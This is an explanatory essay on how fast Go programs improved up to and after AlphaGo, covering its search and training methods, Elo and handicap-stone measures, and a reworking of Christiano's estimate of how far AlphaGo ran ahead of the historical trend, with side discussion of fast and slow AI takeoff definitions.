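# How fast AI has improved since AlphaGo, and how to judge the pace

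## AlphaGo, and the terms in which progress is judged

DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory owned by Google, built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In less than two years, successive versions went from beating the European champion to beating the world's top-ranked player, a result many experts had thought was at least ten years away. People have cited AlphaGo in arguments about the pace of AI ever since. Some treat it as proof that abilities can arrive suddenly, others as an example of what happens when a rich laboratory takes up a problem that few had worked on.

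In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, put the search space at more than a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros) times that of chess, so a program cannot work through every line of play.

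### The matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the three-time European champion. It beat him 5–0 at DeepMind's London office on 5–9 October 2015. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a head start. DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016. Fan did better in five informal games with less thinking time per move, winning two of them, as Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, a review from March 2016.

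A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the South Korean winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul on 9–15 March 2016. Lee won the fourth game. Around New Year 2017, another version, AlphaGo Master, played top professionals online and won all 60 games. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China, on 23–27 May 2017. It won the first game by half a point, but that margin is weak evidence of how close the two players were, because the program was trained on wins and losses, not points.

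AlphaGo Zero followed on 19 October 2017, when *Nature* published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger Zero, trained for longer, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, another earlier version.

### How the programs chose a move

The versions that beat Fan and Lee combined two neural networks with a search. A neural network is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, which training tunes until its outputs fit the examples. The policy network gave a probability for each possible next move from a board position. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from human expert games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time (the previous record was 44%). DeepMind then improved it by having it play against itself and making the moves that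 led to wins more likely. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. For the match with Fan, DeepMind trained it on games that the policy network had played against itself, and for the match with Lee, on fast games that the full AlphaGo program had played against itself.

Neither network looks ahead. For that AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which earlier Go programs had used too. The search runs many simulated continuations from the current position, and at each step in a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U, where

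U = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + N).

Here P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search tries moves with a high P early. As N grows, the bonus U shrinks, and the search keeps trying the move only if its results are good. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program evaluates it with the value network and also with a quick, rough playout to the end of the game. It then uses the result to update Q for every move along the path. After all the simulations, it plays the move that has done best. The policy network reduces the number of moves the search has to consider, and the value network reduces how far ahead it has to look.

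AlphaGo Zero kept the search but dropped much of the rest. It used no human games and no hand-made features (the descriptions of Go patterns that programmers had written into earlier versions). It also dropped the quick playouts, and a single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. The only human knowledge it used was the rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original.

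Training started from random play. In each position of a self-play game the search produced a set of move probabilities, π, which were usually much better than the network's own first guess, p. The finished game gave a result z, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, to compare with the network's forecast v. Silver and colleagues then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the network's adjustable numbers θ small. The improved network made the next round of searching stronger, which gave better targets to train on, and the cycle repeated. After 36 hours of training, the program was better than the one that had beaten Lee Sedol. It played the 100–0 match after 72 hours of training and 4.9 million self-play games.

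The team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than Zero's network did, but Zero was beating it within the first day of training. Since the networks shared a design, the difference came from how they had learned, and it showed that a network can be better at imitating experts but worse at Go.

### Ranks, stones and Elo ratings

Go learners advance down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu, then up through the amateur dan grades. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, on which Fan Hui was 2 dan and Lee Sedol 9 dan. When players of unequal strength meet, the weaker one can start with extra stones on the board. A difference of one amateur rank is worth roughly one stone, and the professional ranks are much closer together.

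For programs that play one another thousands of times, Elo ratings are more useful. The Elo scale, which chess players also use, gives each player a number such that the difference d between two ratings fixes the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. According to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, one stone is worth about 230 Elo points on DeepMind's chart, though he does not entirely trust the conversion. With d = 230, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.575)), or about 0.79, so a player one stone stronger should win about 79% of games. "Stone" here is a unit of rating, and a gap of ten stones does not mean that ten extra stones on the board would make the game even.

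(The formula printed in the AlphaGo Zero paper has the constant e where the usual one has 10. That would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%. But the same paper equates 200 points with a 75% chance of winning, and base ten gives 76%, so the usual formula is evidently the right one.)

The ratings below come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. The gaps and expected scores follow by arithmetic.

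| Version | Elo rating | Lead over the version above | Expected score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | – | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |

Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master under much longer time limits, which fits the last row well. Master had the same network design and learning algorithm as Zero but started from human games and kept the hand-made features, so human knowledge held the program back only modestly at this level. Search mattered far more. When Zero's network played its first choice without lookahead, it rated 3,055, over 2,000 points below the full program.

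One weakness of these ratings is that programs descended from one another tend to get inflated ratings when they play mostly among themselves. To counter this, Silver and colleagues included the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches in the calculation, which ties the scale to human players. But those matches total only ten games, and none involved Master or Zero. Every rating above AlphaGo Lee's 3,739 is therefore based on games between programs.

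### Rate, acceleration, discontinuity, lumpiness and surprise

After the Fan Hui match, the president of the British Go Association, whom Brundage quotes, spoke of a "large, sudden jump in strength". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could improve very abruptly, was struck instead that only about two years separated programs that could not challenge a professional from programs far beyond any human. Both claims could be true, or only one. People tend to mix up at least five separate claims in such remarks.

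The simplest claims about pace concern the *rate of progress*, which is how much a stated measure improves per year. The rate can be high without large, sudden jumps. The best chess programs kept getting stronger for decades, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends by a group that studies the future of AI, finds no jump worth more than ten years of progress in their Elo ratings between 1984 and 2018.

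*Acceleration* is a change in that rate. Land speed records had been creeping up by 1.8 miles per hour each year; shortly after the first jet-propelled car they began to rise by 164. Yet against a single straight-line trend through all the records, no one record came more than ten years early. (If one splits the history into several straight lines, four records did, by 12 to 25 years. The answer depends on which trend one thinks a sensible observer would have drawn.)

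A *discontinuity* is a jump above the trend, and AI Impacts measures it in years. Take the improvement since the last data point, divide it by the past yearly rate, and subtract the years that actually went by:

discontinuity = (new value − old value) / past rate − years elapsed.

In the group's example, a measure has been growing by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It separately judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for a departure from it to mean much, and if so calls the jump robust.

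The calculation divides by the past rate of progress, so a slow history produces very large figures. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower of 1889 was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built. It was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, but the record had barely moved in thousands of years. The tower also shows that a discontinuity can occur without surprise or acceleration. Parisians watched it go up for two years, and nobody built anything taller for four decades afterwards.

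*Lumpiness* is the extent to which progress comes from a few big advances rather than many small ones. It differs from discontinuity, though the two are easy to confuse. If a measure improves only when a new machine comes out, once every 20 years, by 40 units each time, all its progress comes in lumps. But the long-run rate is 2 units a year, so each machine brings 20 years' worth of progress after a 20-year wait, and the formula gives a discontinuity of zero. Conversely, even among the trends where AI Impacts found a large and robust jump, such jumps accounted for only 38% of the total progress on average.

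Fast progress can also come from many separate improvements, most of them small. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson, describes the program that beat the best humans at Arimaa, another board game. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year, enough to win roughly ten games in eleven against its former self. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few more added 25 to 35 each, and many small ones made up the rest. The comment is a second-hand summary of a technical paper, so the exact breakdown may not be reliable.

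*Surprise*, finally, is the gap between what observers expected and what happened, and it can be large even when progress stays on trend. AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, changed many researchers' minds about the approach, but AI Impacts finds no jump of more than ten years in the contest's error rates. I would not rely heavily on this case, because there were only two earlier years of results to compare with, but it does show that a change of opinion doesn't measure a jump.

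AI progress sometimes surprises people because they are tracking the wrong measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but the effects people care about are not proportional to it.

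### Fast and slow takeoff

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from the question of how fast *takeoff* would be. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or begins to transform the economy. In a slow takeoff, AI's effects grow visibly for years first, so governments and researchers can test weaker systems and react. In a fast takeoff, they get little or no warning, so safety measures have to be ready beforehand.

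Writers define slow and fast takeoffs differently. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified them by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output, which Kokotajlo sets out for AI Impacts. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

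According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19% a year. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than any growth in modern economic history, and it could well count as moderate by Bostrom's timescales.

Kokotajlo looked for historical precedents by applying the same ratio to estimates of past world output. He searched for any doubling that was not preceded by another taking up to four times as long. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Output figures for such remote times are largely guesswork.

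*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could develop gradually and still not show up in world output until very late, because it starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose world output is 100, of which AI contributes 1, and AI's part quadruples every year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output in the next four years is then about 106, 121, 172 and 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, with no four-year doubling before that. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI's contribution grew at a constant rate throughout.

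Others measure takeoff by what AI can do. In a model that Astral Codex Ten describes, the researcher Tom Davidson measures the time from AI being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to its being able to do all of them. He estimates this would take about three years. Progress along that path is continuous, but three years is still very little time for a society to adjust.

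## The record of Go programs: how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

The record of Go programs before AlphaGo is patchy, which makes it hard to say how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was. A Swedish association tested chess programs against each other every year on matched computers, but nobody did the same for Go. The surviving evidence consists of programmers' estimates, ranks that programs earned on a public game server, and exhibition games in which a strong human gave the program a head start.

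### Program strength before AlphaGo

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for MIRI, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and this is the usual figure for the trend. Its best evidence is from KGS, an online server where people and programs play each other and receive ranks. Zen, a leading program, gained close to one dan a year there between 2009 and 2013, and the dates at which various programs first held each rank show a similar rate.

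The data for the earlier decades are much less reliable. Grace had estimates for those years from a Go wiki and from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that the data from before KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Handicap games give another measure of progress. Until 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan held a yearly computer Go tournament and had the winning program play three young trainee professionals, who were about amateur 6 dan. It offered a larger prize each time a program won with a smaller head start. A program called Goliath won with a 17-stone head start in 1991, and HandTalk won with 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and with 11 in 1997. No program ever won with 9. That is an improvement of about a stone a year. It came unevenly, but the prizes were set two stones apart, so even steady progress would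 have looked uneven.

*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, puts such games on one scale. It counts one amateur grade as one handicap stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone, and it sets a professional 9 dan equal to an amateur 9 dan. A program that beats a professional 9 dan with a four-stone head start is therefore playing at about amateur 5 dan. The table applies this scale to some of the games listed on computer-go.info.

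| Date | Program | Opponent it beat | Head start | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath | three young 5 dans | 17 stones | 13 kyu |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk | trainees, about 6 dan | 11 stones | 6 kyu |
| Dec 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, professional 4 dan | 7 stones | about 1 kyu |
| Mar 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, professional 9 dan | 4 stones | 5 dan |
| Feb 2016 | Zen | Atsushi Ida, professional 8 dan | 4 stones | 5 dan |
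| July 2016 | Zen | Cho Hye-yeon, professional 9 dan | 2 stones | 7 dan |
| July 2017 | Zen | Chun-Hsun Chou, professional 9 dan | none | 9 dan |

A win only shows that the program was probably at least that strong, and most of these rows are single games. Still, the rate of one stone a year seems to average very different periods. The programs gained about half a grade a year from 1997 to 2008, and about 1.4 grades a year from 2008 to early 2012. Then, for nearly four years, no program on the list except AlphaGo beat a professional on the full board with a head start of fewer than four stones.

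According to computer-go.info, faster processors did little for Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, which seems to explain the slow stretch. Chess programs could use the extra speed to look further ahead, but Go programs had no good way to use it until 2006, when Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the method that became the basis of Monte Carlo tree search. Programmers could easily spread this search over many processors. In 2009, programs began to hold low dan ranks on KGS. In December 2010 John Tromp, a 2-dan amateur, beat The Many Faces of Go 4–0 to settle a bet that he could beat a computer. Thirteen months later he lost a rerun 3–1 to Zen, which had by then reached 5 dan on KGS.

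Three or four years before AlphaGo, Go programs already played at a strong amateur level, better than the great majority of people who play the game, but they had stopped improving. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 without a handicap in 2014 and beat Zen 3–1 a year later.

Go programs started to improve again because of neural networks. The Chessprogramming wiki records that in 2014 two teams independently tried training deep networks to choose Go moves. One team, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, trained an eight-layer network on the games of human professionals. By the *Hundred and eleventh KGS Computer Go Tournament* (2015), at least one entrant, oakfoam, was also using an eight-layer network. The best version of Facebook's darkforest, which combined a network with tree search, was a solid 5 dan on KGS. Brundage puts that at two or three dan above its level a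 few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, Zen19X, briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016, reportedly thanks to neural networks. DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result that same month, so some of the field's acceleration came before anyone outside DeepMind could have learned from AlphaGo.

This series is not very reliable for the 1990s. HandTalk's wins against the trainees put it at 6 to 8 kyu, but in 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, beat it after giving it at least 17 stones, which would put it below 22 kyu. Gailly may have had a weaker, commercial version, but he had also played many games to learn its weaknesses, whereas the trainees of 1995 had each met it only once before. Programs that use tree search play less predictably, so opponents' familiarity with a program was a smaller problem after 2006. Even then, single games could suggest different strengths. At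 one event in 2012, Fuego beat a 6-dan amateur who gave it two stones, which suggests at least 4 dan. But Fuego's *Exhibition Games* reports that a professional 9 dan who gave it six stones crushed it, which suggests less than 3 dan.

### Two forecasts from one trend

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, Bostrom wrote that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years after the book came out.

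The later forecast was much worse despite having three more years of data, and this may be partly because of how the remaining distance was measured. Zen was 5 dan in 2011. If a professional 9 dan is equivalent to an amateur 9 dan, Zen had four grades to go, and at one grade a year it would get there in 2015, which is Yamashita's date. But if every rank counts as a full step, a program at amateur 6 dan in 2014 had ten steps left (amateur 7 dan and nine professional ranks), which would take ten years at the same pace. Bostrom may not have reasoned this way, but treating the closely spaced professional ranks as full steps is an easy mistake, and it would more than double the predicted wait.

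The flat years after 2012 also pushed forecasts back. A program that needed four stones against a top professional in 2012 still needed about four in 2014, so the same method applied in 2014 would have given 2018. Lowering the expected rate of progress to match recent results would have given an even later date. Brundage argues that Yamashita would probably have moved his date back if he had redone his calculation in 2015. Yamashita's near miss was therefore partly luck, because he didn't foresee the stall or the neural networks that roughly made up for it.

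### Christiano's estimate

In a discussion with Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano estimated how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was. He revised his estimate as he went, and the revisions are as informative as the final estimate.

Christiano first measured the progress in stones. The best programs of 2012 were about 4–5 dan, and the trend was one stone a year. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4–5 stones stronger than those programs on DeepMind's chart. Christiano attributed one of those stones to the greater computing power AlphaGo used while playing. That leaves 3–4 stones in four years, which is no faster than the trend. He also thought this version was within one or two stones of the best humans, so he didn't consider the further improvement needed to beat Lee Sedol a big discontinuity either.

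But the first version was a prototype that was still improving quickly, so Christiano thought it fairer to look at where the program ended up. AlphaGo Zero was about 8 stones stronger than that first version. This put it 7–10 stones ahead of the trend, with about 3 of those stones due to computing power. He settled on an estimate that AlphaGo came roughly five or six years early.

Then he redid the sum in Elo points. DeepMind had put its strongest program about 3,200 points above what Christiano took to be the 2012 level, and he thought 200 points a year was a better figure for past progress. With the formula for a discontinuity from the previous section,

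3,200 / 200 − 5 = 16 − 5 = 11 years.

Go programs had made sixteen years' worth of progress in five years, which put them 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano subtracted at least two years for the hardware used in play and some more for ratings inflated by self-play, which left a lead of 7–9 years. He later edited the message to say that his best guess, all things considered, was about 10 years, and conceded that this was much bigger than his earlier estimate of 5. He also admitted that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

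### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The estimate has few inputs, and one can change each separately. The next table leaves out the deductions for hardware and self-play. It takes the 2012 level as 1,900 points, roughly where DeepMind (2017) places Crazy Stone on its chart of Elo ratings. The slower and faster past rates come from the handicap games above, counting each stone as 230 points.

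| Inputs | Points gained | Past rate, points a year | Years elapsed | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own | 3,200 | 200 | 5 | 11 |
| One full stone a year | 3,200 | 230 | 5 | 9 |
| The fast rate of 2008–2012 | 3,200 | 330 | 5 | 5 |
| The slow rate of 1997–2008 | 3,200 | 110 | 5 | 24 |
| Start in 2015 instead of 2012 | 3,200 | 200 | 2 | 14 |
| Stop at the version that beat Lee Sedol | 1,840 | 200 | 4 | 5 |
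| Stop at the version that beat Fan Hui | 1,240 | 200 | 3 | 3 |

**The past rate** matters most, and it has the worst data. I would give little weight to the 24-year figure, because a rate based on HandTalk's level in 1997 has all the problems of those early games. I would give more weight to the fast rate, since it comes from the era of tree search, but it covers barely more than three years and stops just before the programs stalled. The long-run average is a reasonable compromise between them, but it doesn't describe how fast Go programs improved in any particular decade.

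**The start date** affects how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo appears. Christiano calls the lower end of his 3,200-point gap the 2012 system. But *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes testing AlphaGo against the latest available version of each rival program, so the Crazy Stone on DeepMind's chart was probably a program from about 2015. The handicap games suggest that the best programs had hardly improved since 2012, in which case its rating is a fair stand-in for the 2012 level. But then the gap can equally be measured from 2015, which makes AlphaGo Zero 14 years early. The version that played Fan Hui was 4–5 stones stronger than earlier programs. That gain is on trend if measured from 2012, but if measured from 2015 it came almost at once, which makes that version about four years early.

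Starting in 2012 seems fairer to me. Progress in Go had come in bursts before, so a few flat years were normal, and some of AlphaGo's gain brought Go programs back to the trend. In 2015, though, it would have been much harder to tell whether the slowdown was temporary.

AlphaGo matched the top professionals about on time, but its large lead over them came early. Zen was 5 dan in 2011 and 2012, and at one grade a year a program should have drawn level with the top professionals in 2015 or 2016, which is when it happened. AlphaGo then went far past the best humans within about a year and a half. Christiano said much the same: the program was slightly ahead of schedule for beating the best humans, but it beat them by a huge margin.

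Zen's later results show that a program outside DeepMind reached professional level perhaps a year later than the old trend implied. In March 2016, Zen needed a three-stone handicap to beat Koichi Kobayashi, a professional 9 dan. Later that year it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, also a 9 dan, and by July 2017 it had beaten a 9 dan 2–0 in even games.

Stones and Elo points give different answers, and it isn't obvious which to prefer, but they agree fairly well when programs are compared with each other. AlphaGo on a single machine gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77% of the games. Silver and colleagues used a slightly unusual handicap, so the four stones were worth only three free moves. Winning 77% is worth another 210 Elo points, or 0.9 of a stone, which makes the single machine about 3.9 stones better. The version spread over many machines beat the single machine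 77% of the time, which adds another 0.9 and brings the total to 4.8 stones. The Elo ratings give a gap of 1,240 points, or 5.4 stones at 230 points per stone. Both totals are close to Christiano's 4–5.

The agreement breaks down when humans are included. Brundage put Lee Sedol at around 3,500 points, some 1,600 above Crazy Stone, which is a gap of seven stones at 230 points a stone. Yet Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a professional 9 dan, with a four-stone head start in 2014, and lost to Cho Chikun with three stones in 2015. Neither man was playing at Lee's level by then, which explains some of the difference. The rest may be because a stone is worth more Elo points among very strong players, who seldom waste an advantage. If the gap was about four stones, each was worth 400 points. Steady progress of one stone a year would then have meant about 400 points a year near the top, and AlphaGo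 Zero would be only 3,200 / 400 − 5 = 3 years early. That figure is probably too low, because it applies the top players' points per stone to the whole climb. But it shows that a trend that is steady in stones may not be steady in Elo points.

**Inflated ratings** could also account for a few years of the discontinuity. AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, whose rating is the highest that games against humans support. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, but that result doesn't establish the size of the gap, because a program with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99% and would win all 100 games fairly often. If the true gap were 800 points, AlphaGo Zero would be about 650 points weaker than its rating, and the discontinuity would shrink by three years, to about 8. The true gap is unknown, but an error of this size would be enough to explain Christiano's reduction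 from 11 years to 7–9 without any deduction for hardware.

Grace attributes about half of the old trend to faster computers, so the trend already includes ordinary hardware growth, and only the computing power AlphaGo used beyond that should be deducted from its lead. She also finds that doubling a Go program's computing power added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Gaining 400 points, or two years of progress, from hardware alone would then take at least four doublings, or sixteen times the usual computing power. The version that beat Fan Hui used more than that. But Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four of Google's TPU chips, while the version that beat Lee used 48. Extra hardware during play therefore can't explain the last and largest part of the climb, although the computing power used in training might.

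Christiano's estimate that AlphaGo Zero was 10 years ahead of the trend is defensible, but given this uncertainty, I would treat it as the middle of a range from about 3 to 14 years. AlphaGo Zero could therefore fall on either side of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. The version that beat Lee was somewhere between zero and five years ahead.

### Was the measure chosen to fit?

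Yudkowsky distrusted measuring playing strength in stones. He argued that Elo is the obvious measure, so when someone uses stones in hindsight, one should suspect that they tried measures until they found one that made the past look predictable. He asked what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He also doubted that programs had started at amateur 5 dan, because reaching professional 9 dan in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He wondered whether they had earned the 5-dan rank only under narrow conditions, such as very fast games.

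Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points. And nobody had drawn the graph of Go progress with hindsight, he said, because it dated from 2014. (Grace's report, which he had cited for the trend, carries a date of December 2013, which makes his case slightly stronger.)

The reply deals with part of the objection, since Grace and Bostrom had both published the rate of one stone a year before AlphaGo. But Christiano didn't choose the start date, the end point or the conversion between stones and Elo until 2021, and the table above shows how much those choices matter. Yudkowsky was also right about the direction of the effect. Christiano's estimate of how early AlphaGo came rose from five or six years in stones to 11 years in Elo.

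Yudkowsky's suspicion about the 5-dan rank was reasonable but probably wrong. Zen did earn the rank in fast games, at 15 seconds a move. But in March 2012 it beat Takemiya in two games where each side had three hours, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four stones. The four-stone win also implies a rank of 5 dan.

### Chess as a comparison

Unlike Go, chess has a record of programs tested against one another on standard hardware. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has run thousands of these games at tournament speed, and it publishes Elo ratings with error bars. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compares the top program on the SSDF list at the end of each year with a straight-line trend. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress at the trend rate. Grace puts the normal pace on this list at about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007.

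Even the 2008 jump came partly from a change in the test. That year the association moved to new computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. A new version of the leading program, Rybka, joined the list at the same time. Ratings on two other lists also rose sharply around then, with no change in hardware, so Grace concludes that the new program and the new computers each produced a large jump. At 50 points a year, the better computers alone would equal more than two years of progress.

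AlphaGo's record also mixes gains from software and hardware, with much less evidence to separate them. The site computer-go.info compares programs that ran on anything from a two-core laptop to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. A list that tested Go programs on fixed hardware might have shown a smaller jump in 2015, or the same jump spread over several years.

The chess list is limited too, because it covers only programs on standard hardware. It can't show whether IBM's Deep Blue, which ran on a special-purpose machine when it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a jump. When Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like, Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion but guessed that it would rise faster around Deep Blue, level off, and rise again with DeepMind's programs. The SSDF ratings are steadier than that, but they describe ordinary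 programs that people could run at home. AlphaGo, a one-off system on a large cluster, was more like Deep Blue than like any program on that list.

Still, the difference between the games is large. In the 22 years to 2007, the best chess program on the list gained about 1,100 points. The best Go program gained nearly three times as much in the five years to 2017, by DeepMind's ratings. Christiano attributed much of the difference to how few people had worked seriously on Go before. Individuals, pairs and small university groups had written most of the programs in Grace's survey, whereas DeepMind put a team of 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo.

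## How much of AlphaGo's gain came from computing power, data and effort

A Go program can get stronger because its programmers find better methods, or because they give it more computing power, more games to learn from or more of their own time. DeepMind measured the effect of computing power by running the same program on hardware of very different sizes.

### One program on many machines

Silver and colleagues describe the experiment in their 2016 paper. Every version used the same trained networks and had two seconds per move. The smallest ran on 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics chip (GPU), and the largest on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. GPUs suit neural networks because they do many simple calculations at once. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

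| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 | – | – |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 | 557 | 557 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 | 112 | 112 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 | 40 | 40 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 | 47 | 16 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 | 142 | 176 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 | 61 | 94 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 | 28 | 42 |

The rating rose by 987 points, more than four stones, with no change in what the program had learned. But over half of that gain came from adding the second GPU. The first four versions each ran 40 lines of search in parallel, and with only one GPU, those searches probably spent most of their time waiting for it. When DeepMind gave the program eight GPUs but only one line of search, its rating was 2,203, almost the same as the one-GPU version's. So the first gain in the table came mostly from removing a bottleneck.

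The program gained 278 points when it went from 8 GPUs to 280, or about 54 points per doubling of GPUs. The last increase, from 176 GPUs to 280, may have added nothing. The larger version won 53% of its games against the smaller one, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 67%.

### Adjusting for hardware

Brundage published his review the day before the match with Lee Sedol began, and these ratings were his main evidence. He thought people were comparing AlphaGo, which more than a dozen leading researchers had built for a huge cluster, with programs that one or two people had written for modest machines. He argued that people should adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating the difference as progress in algorithms.

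Crazy Stone, the strongest rival in DeepMind's tests, ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs and rated 1,929. The one-GPU AlphaGo was only 252 points better, while the version that beat Fan Hui was 1,211 points better. On roughly equal hardware, then, about four fifths of AlphaGo's lead disappears. But with a second GPU the program was already 809 points ahead, which is two thirds of the full lead. Since a bottleneck held back the one-GPU version, the second comparison seems fairer. (Both comparisons favour Crazy Stone a little, because it had five seconds per move.)

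DeepMind also tested the program with parts removed, on the same machine with 8 GPUs. The full program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 1,457, far below Crazy Stone, without both the value and policy networks. But neither that last version nor Crazy Stone had any use for GPUs. Because GPUs made AlphaGo stronger only by running the networks, and the networks would have run too slowly without them, there is no single correct way to divide its gain into a hardware part and a software part.

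Brundage most wanted to see AlphaGo compared with Facebook's darkforest on equivalent hardware, but nobody ran that comparison. The darkforest results he reports still count somewhat against the hardware explanation. Darkforest's biggest version used 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo. Yet its 5-dan rank on KGS was one below Crazy Stone's, while single-machine AlphaGo was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. Darkforest had far fewer CPUs, so the hardware match isn't exact, but GPUs alone clearly weren't enough to reach AlphaGo's strength.

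More hardware had taken one program from amateur to professional strength, so he also concluded that Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap if DeepMind had started the project 10 or 20 years later, with the same algorithm and the computers of that time. If it had started 10 or 20 years earlier, he thought the algorithm would probably have failed. A jump in the record of progress can therefore depend on when someone starts a project.

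### The forecast for the Lee Sedol match

To estimate AlphaGo's strength in the match against Lee, Brundage plotted its ratings against the number of GPUs and extended the trend from two seconds per move to the equivalent of about five minutes. The trend reached roughly 3,500 points, about Lee's level. This estimate assumed that extra thinking time helps as much as extra chips, and that the gains don't shrink at higher levels of play. He admitted that the second assumption might be wrong.

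The assumption was still fairly modest. Going from two seconds to five minutes means 150 times as much calculation, or 7.2 doublings. Rising from 3,168 to 3,500 would then require a gain of 46 points per doubling, slightly less than the 54 that DeepMind found between 8 and 280 GPUs.

The match did not test this forecast because DeepMind had also improved the program, as he had expected. The version that beat Lee later had a rating of 3,739 with only five seconds per move.

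### Human games

The role of data was clearer. AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human moves in 160,000 games by strong players on KGS. Brundage thought nobody could tell how much these games had helped until DeepMind trained a version by self-play alone. Nineteen months later, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, beat every earlier version.

The human games had already proved too few to train one part of the original program, the value network. When Silver and colleagues trained it on them, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same winner, so 160,000 games provide only 160,000 separate results, however many positions they contain. The team replaced them with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, and the two errors became almost equal,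 at 0.226 and 0.234.

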